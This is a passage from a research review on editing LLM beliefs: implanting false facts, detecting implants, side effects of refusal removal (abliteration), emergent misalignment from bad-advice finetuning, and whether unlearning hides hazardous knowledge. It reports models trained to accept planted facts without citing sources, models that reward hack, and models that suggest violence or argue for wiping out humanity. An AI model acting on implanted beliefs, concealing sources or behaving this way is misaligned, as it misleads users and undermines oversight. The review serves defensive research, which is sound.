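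This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which takes single statements that link a subject to an object. Slocum and colleagues implanted detailed stories with supporting evidence, so they had to break each story into such statements, which probably made it less coherent. Still, an attacker who wanted a model to argue for a false claim would face the same problem.

### Holding a belief or repeating a claim

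The distinction between repeating a claim and believing it is useful for models, whether or not they have beliefs in the human sense. Slocum and colleagues judge the depth of a belief by how well it carries over to related tasks, whether it survives scrutiny, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents things it learned in pretraining. If a model asserts a claim only when the question resembles the training text, it is closer to repeating the claim than believing it.

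The methods differed most clearly when models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models given the claim in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on invented documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model with details from those documents.

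Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the implanted beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues tested this by making Qwen3-32B reason at increasing length, up to about 1,200 tokens. An implanted belief can survive even when the model produces the correct information. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F but still settled on 450°F. Models rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning, whether it was true or false.

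Obvious falsehoods were more fragile. A model trained on a false inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Whether this model believes the law therefore depends on the question. The result suggests that an attacker would have more success with claims that fit easily with what a model already knows, such as an invented recent event.

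Evidence from inside the model follows the same pattern. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. Standard probes classed most document-trained falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained on examples of implanted facts, could distinguish most of them from real knowledge. It could not do so for any of the invented events dated after the model's training data ended, or for three of five earlier ones. Even when the stricter probe identifies an implanted claim, the model may still treat it as true, since the probe may be detecting the style of synthetic text.

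It is harder to infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour when someone has trained it to pass the test. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make one model accept any false fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. An ordinary Qwen3-8B did this 9 per cent of the time on simple questions, because it usually attributed the fact to the prompt. After training on documents about 10,000 facts, the rate rose to 86 per cent on facts it had never seen.

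Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the source, which raised the success rate further on several tests. They warn that this may have taught the model to stay silent about the prompt without changing what it believed. When challenged repeatedly, the model still abandoned more of the false facts than models trained on documents about one particular fact. As a partial check, they looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's activations. These words appeared no more often for the false facts than for true ones, which suggests that the model was not internally treating the claims as false.

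A belief can pass all these tests without affecting what a model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task to get credit without solving it, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. The model described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debate and approved of its own hacks. Jose and Stastny then trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by hacking.

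Models that learn to hack in this way can start to misbehave more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. This should not have happened if the model had really come to see hacking as harmless, but its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Stating in the prompt during training that hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

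Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, in this case between hacking and bad conduct. In a separate test, documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views made models adopt those views once they learned to hack. The study covers one model and a belief about what is acceptable, so it may not apply to plain facts such as oven temperatures. But it shows that behavioural tests can miss a difference that matters later. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether an implant has worked is no easier than finding out what an untouched model believes, and that a model with an implant may be playing a role.

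### Finding an implant with the original at hand

A user can remove any implant by going back to the original weights, which for an open-weight model often just means downloading them again. This also removes any useful changes made along with the implant, so it helps to know what changed.

After a single ROME edit, subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives the rank-one update, W′ − W. In the toy example, its rows are (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which are multiples of each other, as expected for a rank-one matrix. Its columns give the direction in which the output moved, from Paris towards Rome. Fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, so the difference is much harder to interpret.

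Comparing a model's activations before and after such training can still reveal what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and modified models on random web text and averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens. These differences pointed to the subject of the implant even though the text was unrelated to it. When they added the average difference to the activations of a model trained on false baking facts, the model answered unrelated requests with recipes.

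They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With up to five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of them. An agent without the activation differences identified it for 39 per cent, using 50 questions. Even the agent with the activation differences gave a detailed and largely correct account for only 30 per cent of the models. The method also worked when the comparison model was the pretrained version instead of the chat model that had received the implant, so a checker does not always need the exact original.

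Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered more detail with less access. Their method needs only the probabilities that the two models give to each next token. It starts from an almost empty text and scores each possible token t by

(1 + β) × log P_changed(t) − β × log P_original(t),

where β sets how strongly to favour tokens that the changed model has become more likely to produce. Suppose β is 1, and the changed model gives "450" a probability of 0.2 and "350" a probability of 0.5. If the original gave them 0.01 and 0.5, the method favours "450" by eight to one, although the changed model itself still prefers "350". A further rule excludes tokens that the changed model finds very unlikely, so that the text stays readable.

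Brzozowski and colleagues tested this method on 20 models with false facts implanted through synthetic documents. For 16 of them, it recovered on average several exact names, numbers or details. The activation method usually found only the general subject. The recovered text also repeatedly mentioned a Dr Elena Rodriguez, who appeared as a baking researcher, a drug regulator and an expert on ancient concrete. She was not part of the intended facts, but the model that wrote the training documents had invented her and used her repeatedly, and the target models had learned about her too.

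These successes depend partly on how narrow the training was. Minder and colleagues found that the traces became much weaker when the training text was more varied, though the implanted belief sometimes weakened too. Broad training of the kind that turns a pretrained model into an assistant left little or no readable trace. An implant added during a large, otherwise useful round of training would probably be harder to find than the ones in these experiments.

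### Working from the edited model alone

Sometimes no trustworthy original exists, for example when an uploader is vague about which model they started from. Youssef and colleagues studied this case for direct edits to single facts. They trained other parts of the model to recover the false answer from the edited matrix. On edits made with ROME, this method recovered the false answer 99 per cent of the time for GPT2-XL, 96 per cent for Llama-3-8B and 91 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell somewhat for kinds of fact absent from training.

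Unlike earlier methods, this one does not require a list of suspected facts. However, it was trained on 600 other edits to the same matrix, and making such edits would normally require the unedited model. A checker would also need to know or guess which editing method the attacker had used.

Their way of reversing an edit asks for less. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one parts in order of size:

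W′ = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …,

where each σ is the size of a part and the vectors a and b give its output and input directions. An edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so it tends to show up in the largest parts. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of these and kept the rest. At best, this restored the original answer in 94 per cent of cases for GPT2-XL and 80 per cent for Llama-3-8B, but only 63 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, where the false answer survived about a quarter of the time. On six general tests, the repaired Llama did as well as the edited one.

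Removing the largest components of the matrix undoes every edit stored in them, including any the user wanted to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, report that they could reverse chosen edits and preserve others, as long as the number of edits was moderate. This suggests that different edits occupy fairly separate components until there are too many edits.

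These repairs rely on the fact that a direct edit concentrates its changes in one or a few matrices. Training on synthetic documents spreads the changes more widely, but it can also lead models to treat other fictional things as real, as Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. After training on documents about unrelated behaviours, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent.

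A checker could look for this confusion without having the original model, but its absence would not show that a model was free of implants. Nutter and colleagues reduced the confusion by training the pretrained version on the documents and adding the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. With this method, the figure for Harry Potter was 25 per cent. In a separate test with false facts, the method made the implants slightly weaker but removed most of the confusion about invented things.

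None of these detection experiments included a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The comparison methods run on random or nearly empty text, which is unlikely to contain the trigger, so their success with false facts may not carry over to triggered behaviours. Comparing the weights directly would still show that something had changed, but not when the change would take effect.

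## What else an edit changes

Every edit has a target, such as one fact or the tendency to refuse, and locality is the degree to which the edit leaves everything else unchanged. To measure it, a tester first has to decide which answers the edit ought to change. If S is the set of inputs with those answers, M is the original model and M′ the edited one, then

locality = the share of inputs x outside S for which M′(x) = M(x).

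An edit should change the model's answers on a set of inputs, S, which is usually larger than the one sentence the editor had in mind. Testers can only sample the inputs outside S. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the example of an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. The model's answer about the sibling's profession should then change too, because the new sibling has their own job. A question about the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" should also get the new answer, but a question about Prince's mother should get the same answer as before.

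Only changes outside S lower locality as defined here. But missing a change inside S leaves the model contradicting itself, so researchers usually test for both problems. Four kinds of test cover most of what can go wrong.

| Test | What should happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated facts | No change | Prince's mother |
| Logically connected facts | Change along with the target | The profession of Prince's sibling |
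| General ability | No change | School mathematics |
| Disposition | No change | Optimism about an uncertain outcome |

Disposition is how a model tends to act when the evidence allows several answers. It is the hardest of the four to test because it has no correct answer to score against.

An edit can preserve existing knowledge but fail to carry over to some related questions. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for AlphaEdit, the method that tries to shield old facts from each update, on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. AlphaEdit scored 1.000 both on preserving existing knowledge and on questions that used another name for the subject, but 0.210 on facts that follow logically from the new one. AlphaEdit and the two other methods tested all scored zero when a question described the subject without naming it, for example by calling Prince "the founder of Paisley Park Records". These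 methods attach the new answer to the internal key that the subject's name produces, and a description probably produces a different key.

### Facts that should change together

Cohen and colleagues named these knock-on changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which also introduced the standard test for them. The simplest method, stating the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, scored best on that test. A model can evidently work out many of the consequences of a new fact when the fact is in its prompt, so the difficulty lies in how editing methods write facts into the weights.

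*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) traced the difficulty of combining a new fact with existing knowledge to a specific place in the model. For example, a model fine-tuned to say that a woman is now a citizen of Japan might be asked who her country's head of state is. The models tested recalled the new fact 97 to 100 per cent of the time and knew 86 to 91 per cent of the facts needed for the second step. Yet without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 30 per cent of the questions that required both. It scored 54 per cent on matching questions about its original knowledge.

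Shi then examined the model's activations just after it read "the country she is a citizen of". They were closer to the new country than to the old one in 23 per cent of questions before the edit, and in only 38 per cent after it. When Shi replaced them with the model's activations for the name "Japan", accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version rose from at most 28 per cent to about 55 per cent. Fine-tuning had trained the model to give the new answer but had mostly left the old country in the representation used in the next step of reasoning.

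An older finding helps explain how the two can coexist. ROME's developers chose which layer to edit using causal tracing, a method that locates where a model recalls a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) showed that tracing does not indicate which layer is best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. The paper suggests that an edit in one layer can override information held in another. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the editor found the original fact, let alone removed it.

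Newer methods improve on these results but don't solve the problem. Shi's method trains the model to represent "the country she is a citizen of" the same way it represents "Japan". This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the combined questions to 71 per cent and reduced damage to other facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still answered correctly for only 42 per cent of the neighbouring facts it had known, such as other people's citizenship, and 83 per cent of unrelated facts. Shi's method raised these figures to 66 and 92 per cent. Shi trained a separate adapter for each case, so the damage did not accumulate across edits.

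*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a score 9.4 per cent higher than the best earlier method on questions that chain two to four facts. In that test, the editor supplied the other facts in the chain that had to change and a list of facts to preserve. In practice, someone would first have to work out those lists, and there is no complete index of which facts in a model depend on which others.

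### Damage from many edits in a row

A single edit barely affects general ability, but small errors add up over many edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated AlphaEdit's published experiments and then continued past 3,000 edits, where AlphaEdit's developers had stopped. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. The score for neighbouring facts starts below 100 because the original model already got some of them wrong.

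| Edits made | Prefers the new answer | Neighbouring facts right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 89.5 |
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 69.0 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 52.9 |

After 2,000 edits, nearly every edit had worked, but the model's score on neighbouring facts had fallen by about 20 points. By 5,000, the success rate of the edits themselves had dropped to 49 per cent, which is about chance because the test compares the new answer with only one alternative. Llama-3-8B partly recovered by 10,000 edits, but GPT2-XL and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did not. A second set of facts, whose neighbouring questions were less closely related to the edits, showed no loss at 2,000 edits, so whether a method appears to leave other facts unchanged can depend on which neighbours are tested.

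General ability lasted longer and then fell steeply. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on the older MMLU test had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1. The model's ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous was stable up to about 5,000 edits and then declined sharply. None of the edits concerned safety, so a long enough series of ordinary factual edits can damage refusal as a side effect.

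AlphaEdit's guarantee does not prevent this because it holds only for the facts in the sample used to define the protected directions. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that using a finite sample makes the protection approximate, and cites work showing that the small effects that get past it accumulate. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the eventual collapse to the largest rank-one parts of each weight matrix. A model's general abilities depend heavily on these parts, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them.

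Their method preserves those parts and still worked after 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) also reports strong general performance at 20,000 edits, while the methods it was compared with declined sharply after 5,000. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) presents a method that relaxes AlphaEdit's strict protection. It kept more of Llama-3-8B's knowledge, mathematics and coding ability over 10,000 edits, although AlphaEdit did slightly better on neighbouring facts in one comparison. All three results come from the methods' own developers, and AlphaEdit also looked stable in its developers' tests, which ended before the damage appeared. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit barely worked on small Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models. The newer methods probably raise the number of edits a model can take, but nobody has shown that they remove the limit.

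The limit matters to people who want to keep a model up to date by editing it, but it offers little protection against someone implanting one false claim.

### Mathematics after refusal removal

Removing refusal changes a behaviour instead of a fact, so the relevant tests measure ability and disposition. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compares published tools for directional ablation on chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For three of the models, Young could compare scores on general knowledge, common sense and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) before and after editing with three tools.

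Changes in the mathematics score ranged from a gain of 1.51 percentage points to a loss of 18.81, both in Yi-1.5-9B. That model solved 70.9 per cent of the problems before editing, 72.4 per cent after an edit by a single-pass tool, and 52.1 per cent after an edit by a tool that searches automatically through many versions. The gain is within the margin of error, but the loss is far outside it. Mistral-7B lost less than one point with every tool.

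The damage to Yi's mathematics seems more likely to come from how the search tool made its edit than from a direct dependence on the refusal direction. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some internal mechanisms, but if Yi's mathematics depended directly on its refusal direction, every effective edit should have damaged it. The gentler tools may also have removed less refusal. Young measured remaining refusal only for the search tool, and ran each edit once.

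The usual checks would not have revealed Yi's loss. Its general knowledge score fell by only 1.6 points, and the edit shifted its first-token predictions on harmless prompts less than Mistral's (a KL divergence of 0.25 compared with 0.32), although Mistral's mathematics was unharmed. Young's later comparison of older and newer models showed the same problem more systematically. Across 56 modified models, first-token divergence had no correlation with the change in ability (−0.03), while divergence measured over whole answers had a moderate one (−0.48). Averages can also hide damage. The adjusted edit lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores by 21 points on average, but its MMLU-Pro score fell by 10 points and one of its coding scores fell by 53.

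### Optimism in a stock-picking test

An edited model can keep its abilities and still make different decisions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this by having models predict whether a stock would rise or fall over the next week, a task no model can do well. If two models given the same evidence consistently make different predictions, the difference must come from inclination, because neither has any skill at the task.

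The experiment compared the official versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with abliterated versions published by the same uploader. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' reports and a debate between experts, predicted whether the stock would rise or fall, stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and wrote a sentence admitting the weak point of its decision. Each model made 5,400 predictions, covering 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks with five repetitions, for a total of 21,600 across the four models. The official models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove and any difference between the versions was a side effect.

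The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the official one (95 per cent interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The intervals allow for predictions from the same week being related. Fafuła had registered this hypothesis in advance. Both versions in each pair were given the same news, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, although the market rose by about 15 per cent over the whole period.

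The abliterated Qwen's average stated confidence rose by 0.109, while the abliterated Gemma's fell by 0.008. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its calls with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16 to 30 per cent. Fafuła argues that these results rule out the idea that an uncensored model simply expresses its views more freely, since that should have made both models more confident. Gemma's calls stayed consistent despite its lower confidence, as both versions of each model gave the same call in all five repetitions more than 90 per cent of the time.

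Exploratory analysis also found several smaller changes. Both abliterated models wrote longer admissions of weakness, with fewer words for risk and doubt and more words and phrases such as "although". The official Qwen chose a one-week horizon about 95 per cent of the time, while the abliterated version did so about 55 per cent of the time. Damaged ability does not explain these shifts, because every answer followed the required format and the two Qwen versions followed instructions equally well. The edits did not improve either model's investing.

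Fafuła discarded two sets of results. An early pilot had seemed to show that abliteration removes doubt, but it compared two models compressed with different software, and the result for Gemma's confidence reversed when the models were uncompressed. The pilot models also gave inconsistent answers across five repetitions in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in the clean experiment.

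The other problem was the chat template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the text a model reads. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed this by checking the exact text and token count of each prompt, then discarded the run and repeated all 5,400 calls with the official template. Anyone who compares a community model with its original needs similar checks, because the comparison may otherwise measure the effect of the files supplied with the model instead of the edit. The distinction matters less to ordinary users, who download those files with the model and get answers affected by both.

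The clean result is convincing for these two models on this task, but it covers only one uploader, one language (Polish) and one role, and the uploader has not fully published the editing procedure. There was also no control edit, such as removing an unrelated direction, so the optimism could be specific to refusal removal, or many edits of similar size might produce it.

### When narrow training spreads

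Fine-tuning can change a model's disposition far more. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to programming requests, where the answers contained security flaws but didn't mention them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and training on reward hacking can also produce it.

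According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code did not misbehave, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. These two controls show that the code itself was not the cause. The misbehaviour seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character or intentions of whoever is answering.

The effect does not depend on programming either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight produced broad misbehaviour. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice, so someone skimming the data could miss the problem.

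Emergent misalignment is also different from the loss of refusals. A model without refusals mostly does what users ask, whereas an emergently misaligned one can make harmful suggestions that users didn't ask for. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before the experiment, this model gave some harmful answers in a few narrow areas but was not broadly malicious. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the same training made the ordinary version.

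How strongly open models react varies widely. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight of them on each of 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. They scored each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives in 50 per cent of cases before training and 75 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect.

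The last two models are the newest, but their results are weak evidence that newer models are more resistant. The adapters could reach less of Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design, so the training may have changed it less. Gemma-4-31B had a low average shift, but its shift for deception was 0.425. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since it also fell by nearly seven points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Each combination was trained only once.

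There is no agreed explanation for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues argue that models learn about many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad examples strengthens the malicious ones. They split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million simpler features and found one, which they called a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and the web pages that activated these features most were often stories about villains and domination.

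The most direct test comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which identified a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout training on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on the bad examples produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

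Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misbehaviour was strongest on prompts that the original model already represented as similar to the training data. They reject the idea that the model takes on a new character. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misaligned answers by about half. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict which prompts would draw misaligned answers afterwards.

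The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The persona experiments intervene in the model, so they are stronger evidence about what causes misbehaviour, while distance helps to predict where it appears. There is more evidence against the claim that all such models share one direction. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it worse. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) still found some overlap, with three of the five most important attention components in the same place in every model it compared.

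### Whether "surgical" is a fair description

People who publish abliterated models often describe the edit as surgical. This can be accurate for general ability when the method suits the model, though the damage to Yi's mathematical ability shows how wrong it can be. Fafuła's results contradict the description for disposition. Editing a single fact is surgical only in that most unrelated answers stay the same, since connected facts that should change often don't. Fine-tuning on bad examples is not surgical in any sense.

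Side effects matter least to a malicious user. Someone who wants malware doesn't care whether the model has become more optimistic about shares, and can try several edits and keep the one that harms coding least. Someone who implants a false fact benefits from good locality, because a model that is right about everything else looks trustworthy. Missed ripple effects are a greater risk to that attacker. Users may notice the edit if the model puts the Louvre in Rome but still describes it as a short walk from Notre-Dame.

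Honest deployers face more risk because they rely on the model's judgement. A company might choose an abliterated model to avoid needless refusals, and this would probably work, since refusals of harmless requests fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models in Young's later comparison. But if the company also uses the model to assess loans or investments, the model may have a bias that nobody intended and no standard benchmark measures. The company can check by giving the original and edited models the same sample of real decisions. If a company has fine-tuned a model on bad data by mistake, the remedy is fairly easy, because Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

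An auditor has to find an edit's effects without knowing which behaviours changed. The usual test of emergent misalignment asks eight open-ended questions and reports a single misalignment rate. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates and found that 68 per cent of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Across their eight models, training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by an average of 0.18. They also cite evidence that some remedies only hide the problem, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

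Side effects can also be deliberate. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied a method that removes hazardous knowledge by pushing a model's activations on hazardous text towards a chosen vector, normally a random one. In the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, they replaced the random vector with one associated with positive sentiment. The two versions scored almost the same on the usual tests, with 25 and 27 per cent on hazardous questions and 56 and 55 per cent on general knowledge. But the sentiment version labelled 45 per cent of negative reviews as positive, compared with 17 per cent for the random version and 13 per cent for the original model.

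## Unlearning and whether knowledge is erased or hidden

The two Zephyr models that Dang and colleagues produced scored at about chance on hazardous questions. They may have lost the knowledge, or kept it but been unable to use it. The difference matters little to someone who can only ask the model questions, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to restore the knowledge.

### What would count as erasure

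The standard of comparison is a model that never saw the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call this an oracle: a model trained on the same data minus everything about the unwanted subject. Let A(M, k) be the score of model M on that subject after k steps of further training on it. An unlearned model U has lost the knowledge if

A(U, k) ≈ A(oracle, k)

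for every k. If the two scores match only at k = 0 and U then improves much faster than the oracle, the unlearning has hidden at least part of the knowledge.

Lee and colleagues tested whether matching the behaviour of a model that never learned something, before any retraining (k = 0), is enough to show that the knowledge is gone. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same oracle, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The bilingual model and the third model behaved almost identically before the Korean training,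 so an ordinary test of their answers could not have shown which one still had Korean in its weights. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

Practical unlearning methods start from a worse position. They have no oracle to copy, so they can only approximate its behaviour.

### How unlearning methods work

Most methods train the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

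L = L_forget + α × L_retain.

The first term covers texts on the unwanted subject, and the second covers ordinary texts on which the model should stay the same. α sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. If π is the probability that the model gives to a text it should forget, then

L_forget = log π.

As π falls from 0.1 to 0.001 and then to 0.00001, this term falls from −2.3 to −6.9 and then to −11.5. It has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering π long after the model has stopped producing the text, which can wreck the model. Gradient difference adds a retain term to limit the damage.

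Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a floor under the loss. With π₀ as the original model's probability for the text and β as an adjustable setting,

L_forget = (2/β) × log(1 + (π/π₀)^β).

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient weakens as the model forgets. If β is 1, the gradient is at first as strong as in gradient ascent. Once π, the probability the model gives the text to be forgotten, has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the gradient is only 18 per cent as strong. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) points out that it never quite reaches zero, and proposes an alternative that stops training on a token once the model is uncertain enough about it.

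Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, works on activations instead of outputs. If h is the model's activation vector at a chosen layer while it reads hazardous text, u a fixed random direction and c a number that sets the strength, then

L_forget = ‖h − c u‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two vectors. The retain term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. After training, hazardous text fills the residual stream with a meaningless signal, and later layers can't make sense of it. Dang and colleagues used a close relative of RMU that changed one matrix in each of three early layers. Every weight after the seventh layer stayed exactly as it was, including any that stored biology.

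Other methods try to erase a concept from the model's outputs or activations. Lee and colleagues used one that makes every next token about equally likely when the model predicts unwanted text. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) instead steers the predictions towards those of someone who doesn't know the subject. Dang and colleagues trained a model to remove one direction from its activations on hazardous text, much as directional ablation removes refusal. Removing a random direction lowered Zephyr's average score on hazardous biology and cybersecurity only from 54 to 50 per cent. Removing a direction associated with truthfulness lowered it to 33 per cent, but also lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points.

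These objectives all specify target outputs or activations for the model. None directly measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights, so training can satisfy them by blocking access to it.

### What fast recovery proves

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model briefly and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), Zephyr scored 26 per cent on WMDP-Bio after unlearning with NPO. Three passes through a set of relearning examples raised the score to 51 per cent, and increasing the number of examples to 60 raised it to 63 per cent, close to the 64 per cent that Dang and colleagues measured for the original model.

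Comparison with the original model helps show how much of such a rise comes from newly taught knowledge. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They fine-tuned the original and nine unlearned or defended versions on WMDP biology material at five learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. They counted the steps until a model scored above 60 per cent on WMDP-Bio and averaged the counts over three runs. The table shows a selection of the results.

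| Version of Llama | Score before (%) | Steps at lowest rate | Steps at middle rate | Steps at highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20 | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| RMU | 26 | Not by 510 | 33 | 23 |
| NPO | 28 | Not by 510 | 46 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 23 | Not by 510 | 90 | 50 |

At the three highest rates, all nine versions passed 60 per cent within an average of 20 to 90 steps. The original also improved, so the fine-tuning taught it something, perhaps only the style of the questions. But the original had 12 points to gain, while the RMU version had 34 and needed only 13 more steps at the middle and highest rates. If RMU had erased the biology, relearning it should have taken far longer. A different model, which O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text, needed 126 steps at the highest rate and was still at 48 per cent after 510 steps at the next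 highest.

At the lowest rate, seven of the nine versions had not reached 60 per cent when the test ended, so testing only at that rate would have made most of the methods look effective.

Dang and colleagues obtained stronger evidence without any training. They averaged the difference between the original Zephyr's activations and the unlearned model's, and removed that direction from the unlearned model. Its WMDP-Bio score rose from 27 to 63 per cent, one point below the original's. Removing one direction can't add a thousand facts about biology to a model, so nearly all the knowledge that the test covers must still have been in the unlearned model. The method is a good diagnostic for developers, who have both models. It is no use as an attack, because anyone who has the original model doesn't need to repair the unlearned one.

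### Recovery from a different subject

Unlearned knowledge can also return after training on a different subject. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr on five examples from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, its biology score rose from 27 to 58 per cent. Cybersecurity texts contain almost nothing that would help with the biology questions, so the model must already have known most of the answers. The effect was weaker in the other direction, with five biology examples raising the cybersecurity score from 25 to 34 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the original model.

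This probably happened because they had unlearned the two subjects together, using the same kind of disturbance in the same layers, so training that cancels the disturbance for one subject may largely cancel it for the other. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar effect in networks trained on logical formulas. Training on unrelated formulas revived an erased one, apparently by reversing the original edit through features the formulas shared.

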